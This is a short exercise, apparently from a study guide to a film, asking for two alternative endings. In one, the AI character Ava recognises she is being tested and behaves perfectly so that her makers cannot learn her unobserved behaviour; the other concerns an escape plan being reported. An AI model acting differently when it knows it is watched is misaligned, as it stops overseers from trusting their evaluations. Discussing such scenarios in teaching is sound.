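5. Write down two other outcomes from the same starting point. In one, Ava recognises the test and behaves perfectly all week, and Nathan sells thousands of copies without learning what they do when nobody is checking. In the other, Caleb reports the escape plan on the second day, Nathan repairs the locks and starts work on a new version, and Caleb goes home early, unable to tell anyone about it because he has signed a confidentiality agreement.
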